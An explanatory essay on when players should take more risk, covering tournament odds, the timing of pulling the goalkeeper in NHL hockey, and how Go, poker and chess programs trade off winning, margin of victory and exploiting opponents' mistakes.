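A player with many rivals can be behind before anyone has scored. Suppose Alice and 99 rivals each get a score from the same bell curve, and only the highest score wins. The best rival will be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, so an average score will almost certainly lose.

The next table gives Alice's chance of winning if her rivals all keep to the same bell curve. In the middle column, she doubles her standard deviation. In the last column, she also lowers her average score by half the original standard deviation.

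| Number of rivals | Same spread as the rivals | Double the spread | Double the spread, lower average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 41% |
| 4 | 20% | 31% | 24% |
| 9 | 10% | 24% | 17% |
| 99 | 1% | 11% | 7% |

Against one equal rival, extra spread doesn't change Alice's chance of winning, so it isn't worth any sacrifice, but against 99 it is worth a large one. If she could increase her spread without limit, her chance of winning would approach 50% against any number of rivals, because half the time she would score far above all of them.

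Perkins (2019), in *Optimal Risk in Multiagent Blind Tournaments*, calculated the best strategies for the dice game Yahtzee. In the online version that prompted the study, each player plays alone without seeing the others' scores, and the highest score wins. Winning scores averaged 349 in tournaments of 15 players and 563 in those with more than 10,000. Scoring around 563 usually takes several Yahtzees (five matching dice), so it calls for a different style of play.

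Perkins first computed the strategy with the highest average score and assumed that all the opponents used it. A program then worked backwards from the end of the game to find the strategy most likely to beat the best of them:

| Opponents | Average score of the best strategy | Standard deviation | Rise in the chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 241.6 | 43 | 2.7% |
| 10 | 234.3 | 52 | 9.4% |
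| 100 | 222.1 | 56 | 30.5% |
| 1,000 | 209.1 | 60 | 49.9% |
| 10,000 | 198.3 | 61 | 69.7% |

The last column compares each strategy with maximising the average score. These are relative increases, so against 10,000 opponents the player's chance of winning rises from roughly 1 in 10,000 to 1.7 in 10,000. The gain depends on the opponents playing for a high average. If everyone switched to the same risky strategy, they would all again be equally likely to win.

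### Pulling the goalkeeper

Ice hockey has produced the most detailed evidence on whether people take enough risk when they are behind. A team may replace its goalkeeper with a sixth attacker at any time, which makes it more likely to score but leaves its net empty. Art Ross, a coach in the National Hockey League (NHL), first tried this in the last minute of a playoff game in 1931.

Asness and Brown (2018), in *Pulling the Goalie*, estimated scoring rates from the 2015–16 NHL season. These are the chances of a goal in any ten seconds:

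| | Trailing team scores | Leading team scores |
|---|---|---|
| Goalkeeper stays | 0.65% | 0.65% |
| Goalkeeper pulled | 1.97% | 4.30% |

A team that pulls its goalkeeper clearly concedes more goals than it scores on average, but teams play for points in the league table. The NHL awards 2 points for a win, 1 for a loss in overtime and none for a loss in normal time, so Asness and Brown value a tie at the end of normal time at 1.5 points. Losing by two goals earns no fewer points than losing by one.

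When a team is one goal down, pulling the goalkeeper for ten seconds adds 1.32 percentage points to its chance of equalising and 3.65 to its chance of going two down. Pulling the goalkeeper is therefore worthwhile if the team would gain more than 3.65/1.32, or about 2.8, times as many expected points from an equaliser as it would lose by conceding a second goal. This is certainly true in the last seconds, when the team would lose no expected points by conceding again. Early in the game, the two goals matter about equally, so the goalkeeper should stay on.

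Asness and Brown work backwards from the end of the game in ten-second steps to find when pulling the goalkeeper becomes worth the risk. A team one goal down should pull its goalkeeper with 6:10 left, and a team two down with 13:00 left. If the team that was two down scores, it should put its goalkeeper back until 6:10 remains. They estimate that a team following this plan would gain about four points over an 82-game season compared with one that never pulls its goalkeeper.

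The exact moment matters less than these figures suggest. Suppose a team is one goal down with 6:10 left. The same scoring rates give its chance of scoring the next goal before time runs out:

| Goalkeeper leaves with | Chance of scoring the next goal |
|---|---|
| Never | 19.2% |
| 1:00 left | 23.4% |
| 1:30 left | 25.0% |
| 2:30 left | 27.1% |
| 5:00 left | 28.9% |
| 6:10 left | 28.6% |

The best time by this simpler measure is about 5:00, because the measure ignores the chance of recovering from two goals down. A coach who moves from 1:00 to 2:30 gets about two-thirds of the available improvement.

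Coaches now pull the goalie earlier, but on average they have moved less than halfway to 2:30. Beaudoin and Swartz's *Strategies for Pulling the Goalie in Hockey* reports that in 2007–08 they typically waited until 1:00 remained when one goal down and 1:30 when two down. The average time for a first pull at one goal down was 1:13 in 2013–14 and 1:37 in 2020–21, according to the analyst Meghan Hall's records, cited in The Spokesman-Review's *Here’s why the Kraken and other NHL teams are pulling goalies earlier* (2022). Over the same period, the share of teams that tied the game after pulling the goalie at one goal down rose from 13.5% to 18.1%. Asness and Brown's rates would predict a smaller rise, from about 12% to 15%, so some of the improvement probably has other causes or is luck. Lambert (2026), a former NHL assistant coach, now says the numbers support pulling the goalie at 2:30 when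 one goal down and at 4:00 to 4:30 when two down.

Hockey teams that are two goals behind almost never recover, even when they pull the goalie. Hockey Graphs' *The State of Goalie Pulling in the NHL* (2020) counts 25 recoveries in seven seasons, about 1% of attempts.

### What the models leave out

Asness and Brown's model uses only the score and the time. Beaudoin and Swartz built a simulation that includes penalties and home advantage, and its results also favour pulling the goalkeeper earlier. For an away team one goal down with 3:00 left, pulling the goalkeeper at once earned an average of 0.253 points, compared with 0.205 under the usual practice of that era. Over a season, the more aggressive plans they tried earned 1 to 1.5 points more than that practice. They note that this advantage would vanish if every team adopted such plans.

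The best time to pull the goalkeeper depends heavily on where the puck is. In *A Modification to Pull the Goalie that Takes the State of Play into Account*, Zaman and Tan added the puck's position to Asness and Brown's model, as well as a one-minute delay before the goalkeeper can return. In their version, a team one goal down should pull its goalkeeper with 9:10 left if the puck is near the opponent's net, 5:30 if it is in the middle, and only 0:10 if it is near its own. The puck's position affects the model for only the first ten seconds but moves the best time by nine minutes, so over most of that range, pulling now must be worth nearly the same as waiting a little.

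A more serious doubt concerns the scoring rates, which come from real games where teams mostly pulled their goalkeepers in the last minute or two, with their best attackers on the ice. Players usually tire after about a minute. Dave Hakstol, who coached the Seattle Kraken, told The Spokesman-Review that the earlier a team pulls its goalkeeper, the stronger its second group of players has to be. Coaches may also have picked favourable moments, which would make the tactic look better than it is at an arbitrary time.

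Asness and Brown tested how much this could matter. If a team with six attackers scored 25% less often than they assumed, the best time to pull the goalie when one goal down would be with about 4:00 left instead of 6:10. Waiting until 1:00 would be correct only if the rate fell by 60%, at which point the sixth attacker would be almost useless. Weaker second groups could therefore justify some delay, but not the old habit of waiting until the last minute.

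Hakstol did try early pulls. In 2021–22, the Kraken scored 5 goals with their goalkeeper off the ice and conceded 26, and he became more cautious. The Minnesota Wild, with the same number of opportunities, scored 18 and conceded 18. Luck could easily produce two such extremes among 32 teams. Hockey Graphs found that a team's scoring rate with six attackers in half of its games barely predicted its rate in the other half, so one season is a poor basis for a coach's decision.

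### Why coaches waited

Asness and Brown think that coaches are rewarded for looking competent, which is not quite the same as winning. A coach who pulls the goalkeeper with ten minutes left and loses 5–0 will get the blame, while one who waits until the last minute and loses 2–1 can say that the team played well and was unlucky. People also notice a bad result more when it follows an unusual action than when it follows inaction. A second or third goal against therefore harms the coach in a way that the league table doesn't show.

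Lack of practice may matter too. When the Soviet Union lost 4–3 to a team of American students at the 1980 Olympics, its coach never pulled the goalkeeper, and one of its defencemen later said the team had not trained for it. Asness and Brown also suggest, more tentatively, that very early pulls would spoil close games for spectators by turning many two-goal deficits into three-goal ones.

American football has had a similar argument about the fourth down, a team's last attempt to gain enough ground to keep the ball. Most teams kick the ball away, but analysts have long said that they should try to keep it more often. *Analytics, have some humility* (2023) finds that analysts are too confident in their estimates of the chance of winning, which come from limited data. After allowing for this uncertainty, it still concludes that coaches are too cautious.

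Newspapers in 1931 called Ross's experiment "a gesture of defeat", but the stigma of pulling the goalie has faded as analysts, journalists and fans have accepted the arithmetic behind it. The Ringer's *How Hockey’s Golden Age of Goalie Goals Explains the State of Sports* (2025) reports about 0.4 empty-net goals per game in 2024–25, up from about one every seven games twenty years earlier.

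## Should a game-playing program aim at winning, at the margin or at its opponent's mistakes?

In March 2016 the Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. Go players compete for territory, and whoever has more points at the end wins. AlphaGo often gave up points when it was ahead, which puzzled spectators. The mathematics magazine Chalkdust quotes the journal *Nature* as saying that the program "seems to be holding back its power". The next year AlphaGo beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie by half a point, the smallest possible margin. Okun, who reported from that event, notes that the program tended to play slowly when ahead, which in Go means choosing safe moves that gain little.

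DeepMind trained AlphaGo to win, and a win by half a point counted as much as a win by fifty. If one move keeps a ten-point lead and wins 99.8% of the time, and another gives up nine of those points but wins 99.9% of the time, AlphaGo should play the second.

The same reward makes a program play recklessly when it is losing. An invasion that will probably fail doesn't reduce the reward if it only turns a small loss into a large one. In the game that Lee won, AlphaGo's moves looked very bad once it had fallen behind. Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019) add in *SAI* that when the chance of winning is close to 0% or 100%, that chance hardly differs between good and bad moves, so the program can't distinguish them.

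A coin game in Chalkdust shows how much a player can gain by ignoring the margin. The player has ten turns and may toss up to ten fair coins on each, gaining a point for every head and losing one for every tail. The opponent always finishes with 5 points. Every plan gives an average score of 0, and tossing all 100 coins wins only 31% of the time. But a player who tosses many coins when behind and stops on reaching 6 points wins 51% of the time, with the narrow wins offset by large losses.

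Morandin and colleagues measured how many points a program gives away when it aims only to win. They had Leela Zero, a public program that copies the design of AlphaGo's successor, play 200 games against a weak network on a small 9-by-9 board, and it won them all. Two strong amateurs then judged 20 of these games, mixed with 20 that the researchers' own program, SAI, had won while aiming for a high score. The judges didn't know which program had played which game. By their count, Leela Zero won by 6.3 points on average and SAI by 16.0. They found no wasteful moves in 11 of Leela Zero's 20 games and 18 of SAI's. But SAI had lost 6 of its 200 games.

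### Rewarding the margin

Extra points can help even a program that aims only to win, because its estimate of its winning chances may be wrong. In the forum thread *possible to improve AlphaGo in endgame*, a contributor proposed that the program take more points whenever this barely lowers its probability of winning, as a buffer against blind spots.

A simpler idea is to reward the margin itself. Go programmers had long said that this doesn't work, but Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues (2022), in *Leela Zero Score*, found no published evidence either way. They changed Leela Zero to predict and maximise the final difference in points, and trained it on 1.4 million games against itself on the 9-by-9 board.

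The resulting program played competently but had an odd weakness. It lost 14–1 to Carlo Metta, a strong amateur who co-wrote the paper, despite having a clear advantage in several of the games. In balanced positions it repeatedly tried to increase the margin when it could have settled for a narrow win, and lost as a result. It also seemed to avoid sacrificing a few stones for a better final result.

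A program that maximises its average margin may give up a certain win. Suppose it can either win by half a point for certain or start a fight that it wins by 20.5 points 55% of the time and otherwise loses by 20.5. The fight has an average margin of 0.55 × 20.5 − 0.45 × 20.5 = 2.05 points, so the program will fight, and lose 45% of such games. When it is behind, it is too cautious. It will accept a certain loss by half a point rather than take a 20% chance of winning by half a point if failure means losing by 20.5.

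Leela Zero Score also ended up about 1,500 Elo points weaker than a version of SAI trained on a similar number of games with the usual reward for winning. With that gap, it would win about one game in 5,600 against SAI. Playing for extra points in close games probably can't explain such a large gap by itself, so the program may also have learned less from each game. Pasqualini and colleagues made only one training run, and better tuning might have produced a stronger program.

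Rewarding the margin can work better in other games. *On the Evolution of the MCTS Upper Confidence Bounds for Trees* (2021) compares the two rewards in Carcassonne, a board game in which players score points by placing tiles. Both programs chose moves by simulating 400 continuations. The one that counted points won 48 games to 2 when it moved second and 45 to 4 when it moved first. With so few simulations, it is hard to tell which move was better from wins and losses alone, and the size of each win gives more information.

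In the video game StarCraft, rewarding an agent for winning and rewarding it for its score both had problems. *On Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft* (2018) reports that an agent rewarded only for winning learned poorly against a strong opponent, presumably because it seldom won. An agent rewarded for the game's built-in score sometimes ignored the chance to attack the enemy base and missed its best opportunity to win.

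### KataGo and SAI

KataGo, a Go program that Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, describes, combines the two aims. For a final margin of x points, it maximises the average of

w + c × (2/π) × arctan((x − x₀)/b).

Here w is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, b is the width of the board, and c sets how much points matter. The arctangent curve is steepest at x₀ and flattens on both sides. Before each move, KataGo sets x₀ to its current estimate of the final margin. If x₀ stayed at zero, a program that was 60 points ahead would be on the flat part of the curve, where losing a few points through careless play would barely change the curve's value.

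Wu set c to 0.4 for most of KataGo's training. On a full 19-by-19 board, this makes one point more than expected worth at most about 0.7 percentage points of winning chance. Nineteen extra points are worth 10 percentage points, and the value stays below 20 however many points are added. KataGo would therefore take the certain half-point win in the example above. Wu added the points term mainly to make the program more useful for analysing people's games and for playing with a handicap.

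KataGo also learns to predict the margin and who will own each part of the board, which is different from trying to increase the margin. Wu found that learning these predictions made training more efficient. If the program lost because it misjudged one corner, the final ownership of the board shows where the mistake was, unlike the result alone.

SAI uses a different method. Its network estimates the chance of winning with x bonus points as

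1/(1 + e^(−β(α + x))),

where α is the expected margin and β is how certain the estimate is. Suppose β is 1 and SAI is 10 points ahead. A move that wastes 3 points lowers its chance of winning by less than 0.1 percentage points, which is easy to overlook. If SAI instead calculates as if it had 10 points fewer, the same move lowers the chance from 50% to 5%.

Morandin and colleagues tested milder and stronger versions of this adjustment. The mild one averages the winning chance over every adjustment from none to one that would make the game even. The strong one covers only the part of this range closest to an even game. The table gives the averages for three strong networks:

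| What SAI aims for | Wins as White against a weak network | Average winning margin in those wins | Wins as Black against itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning only | 97.2% | 7.5 | 30.0% |
| Mild adjustment, always on | 96.5% | 16.6 | 11.5% |
| Mild, only when ahead | 95.5% | 23.5 | 29.3% |
| Strong adjustment, always on | 85.2% | 28.9 | 0.8% |
| Strong, only when ahead | 90.7% | 36.2 | 26.8% |

The last column is low even in the first row because White gets bonus points for moving second. The adjustment does the most harm in that column because it gives imaginary points to a program that is behind, which then plays as if the game were level when it should be taking risks. Switching the adjustment on only when SAI is ahead prevents most of the harm.

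Adding imaginary points can help a program that is far behind against a much weaker opponent. In one test, the weak network started with two extra stones, and the strong network, playing White, got 6 bonus points in partial compensation. Two of the strong networks won less than 5% of these games when they aimed only at winning. With a moderate adjustment using imaginary points, they won 12.0% and 22.5%, but a third network didn't improve. Morandin and colleagues had expected the adjustment to help a program play solidly until its opponent made a mistake. In less extreme handicap games, the effect was inconsistent.

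### What is it safe to risk on an opponent's mistakes?

A program that aims at winning normally assumes that its opponent will reply well. In poker, an equilibrium strategy is safe against any opponent but is not designed to exploit bad play. Bad play is common, since people alternate between choices too often and language models repeat themselves.

Suppose Bob plays rock half the time in rock-paper-scissors, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. If Alice always plays paper, she wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average of 0.25 points per round. But if Bob notices, he can play scissors and win every round. If Alice instead plays the equilibrium mix of a third each, she averages 0 whatever Bob does, so she gains nothing from his preference for rock.

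She could compromise by playing paper in 20% of the rounds, chosen at random, and the equilibrium mix in the others. Compared with always playing paper, this cuts her profit from 0.25 to 0.05 and her largest possible loss from 1 to 0.2, so both fall by the same proportion.

Michael Johanson and colleagues found a better compromise in 2007, the *restricted Nash response*. Alice solves an altered game in which Bob must follow his observed habits with probability p and can otherwise play as he likes. If p is below 2/3, Bob's free play can offset his surplus of rock, so Alice's best strategy is still the equilibrium mix. If p is between 2/3 and 8/9, she should play rock a third of the time and paper two-thirds. Above 8/9, she should always play paper.

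| Alice's strategy | Average gain if Bob keeps his habits | Average loss if Bob plays a best response |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium mix | 0 | 0 |
| Paper in 20% of rounds, otherwise equilibrium | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Restricted response in 60% of rounds, otherwise equilibrium | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Restricted response: rock ⅓, paper ⅔ | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Always paper | 0.25 | 1 |

For the same risk of 0.2, the restricted response earns twice as much as the simple mixture. It leaves out scissors, which loses to rock, Bob's favourite move. It also includes some rock, which beats the scissors Bob would need to exploit her paper.

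The difference can be much larger in poker. In *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, Li and Huang (2026) compared the two methods in Leduc hold'em, a miniature poker game. Both methods started from the same estimates of the opponents' habits and gave them a weight of 50%. Against a best response, the simple mixture could lose up to 2.04 chips per hand and the restricted response about 0.15. A best response to a slightly flawed opponent often makes extreme choices between moves that are nearly equal, and an opponent can easily exploit those choices.

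Ganzfried and Sandholm's *safe exploitation*, published in full in 2015, lets a player risk only what the opponent's errors have already given away. In the game with red and black cards, Alice loses an average of 2/3 of a point against Bob's equilibrium strategy if she passes with red instead of betting. If she passes and turns over a red card, Bob can see that mistake and risk the 2/3 of a point it gave him. If he suspects her of bluffing too much, he may want to call every bet. That can lose him at most 1/6 of a point per game, so he can do it for four games and still average at least as much over the whole match as the equilibrium guarantees.

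Only errors count for this purpose, so Bob's winnings don't count if he gains 2 points because Alice happened to draw a black card. The method also doesn't help in rock-paper-scissors, because the equilibrium mix averages 0 against every opponent. Even if Bob plays rock too often, he gives Alice nothing to risk.

Li and Huang instead set a fixed allowance for how much a perfect opponent could win from their program, here 0.15 chips per hand. The program tracks how often its opponent makes each kind of move and ignores differences from equilibrium until it has strong statistical evidence for them. It then calculates a restricted response and checks it against the allowance before playing it. If the response exceeds the allowance, the program tries a more cautious one. A wrong estimate of the opponent can therefore make the program miss profits but can't make it exceed the allowance.

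By the end of 800-hand matches against 24 artificial opponents, the program was earning an average of 0.21 chips per hand above equilibrium, compared with 1.17 for a player who knew the opponents' strategies from the start. One test opponent made deliberate errors to lure the program away from equilibrium, then switched to a best response. It won less than 0.01 chips per hand from the program, but 1.25 from a version with no allowance.

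The guarantee is weaker than Ganzfried and Sandholm's, because the program may lose its allowance on every hand even if the opponent has never made a mistake. It also requires an exact best response, which nobody can calculate in a game the size of Stratego. And the program often had too little evidence to act. If an opponent makes a certain move 28% of the time instead of 10%, confirming the difference takes about a thousand observations. Of 12 opponents with small errors spread over many decisions, the program took advantage of only 1 within 800 hands and 7 within 5,000.

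In real poker, a player has even less information about opponents, because they don't show the hands they fold. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) studies how much a player can learn about this hidden behaviour without falling below the guaranteed result.

### Chess without a queen

The clearest successes against fallible opponents come from chess, which has no hidden information. Leela Chess Zero is a free program that learned by playing against itself. Since 2023 its developers have adapted it to play people at *odds*, meaning it starts without a knight, a rook or even its queen.

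When Leela is missing a rook, every move almost certainly loses against perfect play. Unlike Alice in rock-paper-scissors, it therefore has no guaranteed result to give up, so it can play a move that a perfect opponent would refute.

The first method was a setting called *contempt*, which adjusts the Leela network's estimated chances of a win, a draw and a loss for a difference in strength between the players. Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023) suggests a gap of 250 Elo points for knight odds. A player 250 points stronger would normally score about 81% from an equal position. Grandmaster Sadler, in *Setting up WDL Contempt for Leela in Nibbler*, compares the setting to telling the program how much weaker its opponent is and asking for the best winning chances against them.

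Adjusting for the difference in strength makes the program avoid exchanging pieces. When few pieces are left, an extra rook usually wins without much difficulty. A crowded board gives the weaker player more decisions to get wrong, so the adjustment raises the estimated value of crowded positions more. Leela Chess Zero's developers found that the best setting for the adjustment hardly depended on which pieces were missing. *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) concludes that its main purpose was to allow reasonable openings and avoid forced exchanges.

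Lichess' *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* shows a position where Leela retreats a knight to avoid a trade, even though this objectively worsens its position. Leela also chooses strange pawn formations that few people have experience with. Sadler says it often has to accept an even worse position to create winning chances, for example by sacrificing a couple of pawns on top of the missing piece. A contributor to the forum thread *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025) calls its moves the "trickiest", not the strongest, and doubts that they would work as well against other programs.

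The more positions an ordinary search examines, the more it concentrates on the opponent's best replies, and the more it rates every trap as a mistake. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) fixed this by making the search stop updating the opponent's replies after a certain number of looks. Suppose a trap wins if the opponent makes the natural reply and loses if they find the one refutation. If 60% of those looks went to the natural reply, the search keeps giving the trap a 60% chance of working, even if further search clearly favours the refutation. The program still uses the full search to choose its own moves.

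Joshi tested both methods at queen odds against the same opponent:

| Positions examined per move | Score with ordinary search | Score with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

Against people online, the new search was worth about 150 Elo points.

The developers also trained a special network on games between Leela at knight odds and a program that imitates strong human players. Marcogio9 (2024) reports in *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* that this network beat grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman with 14 wins, 2 draws and 2 losses in an unofficial match at knight odds in 2024, with 15 minutes a side plus ten seconds a move. An earlier program, Komodo Dragon, won 3, drew 8 and lost 10 of its games against grandmasters at the same odds.

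More thinking time helps people, but it isn't always enough to beat a program that starts without a rook. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes games at these odds in which the human players had 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once. Leela won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5 against opponents with an average rating of 2166, roughly the level of a strong club player. The players who beat it traded pieces to reach endgames where their extra material was decisive. They all scored at least 97% on the chess site Lichess's measure of accuracy, while some players lost with 90% to 92%. In blitz games at rook odds against grandmasters from the world's top 50, Leela had won 39, drawn 11 and lost 9 since an upgrade in February 2025.

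In early 2026 the grandmaster Larry Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to score more than half the points in 30 consecutive blitz games against the chess program Leela, with Leela starting without its queen and the human without a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that international masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at the slower of the permitted speeds, three minutes plus one second a move. Only Jeffery Xiong, whose blitz rating is above 2700, succeeded, scoring 20–14. The next best player scored 25–32. Beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average, and many players failed to win endgames in which they were still a piece ahead.

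Leela loses some points because it always plays as if its opponent were strong enough to score 50% at the given odds. If the opening goes badly, it therefore often allows a draw by repetition, even against someone it would probably have beaten. In Jerusalem, the weaker players accepted these draws while the stronger ones played on, so Leela's performance rating was higher against titled players (2417) than against the whole field (2321).
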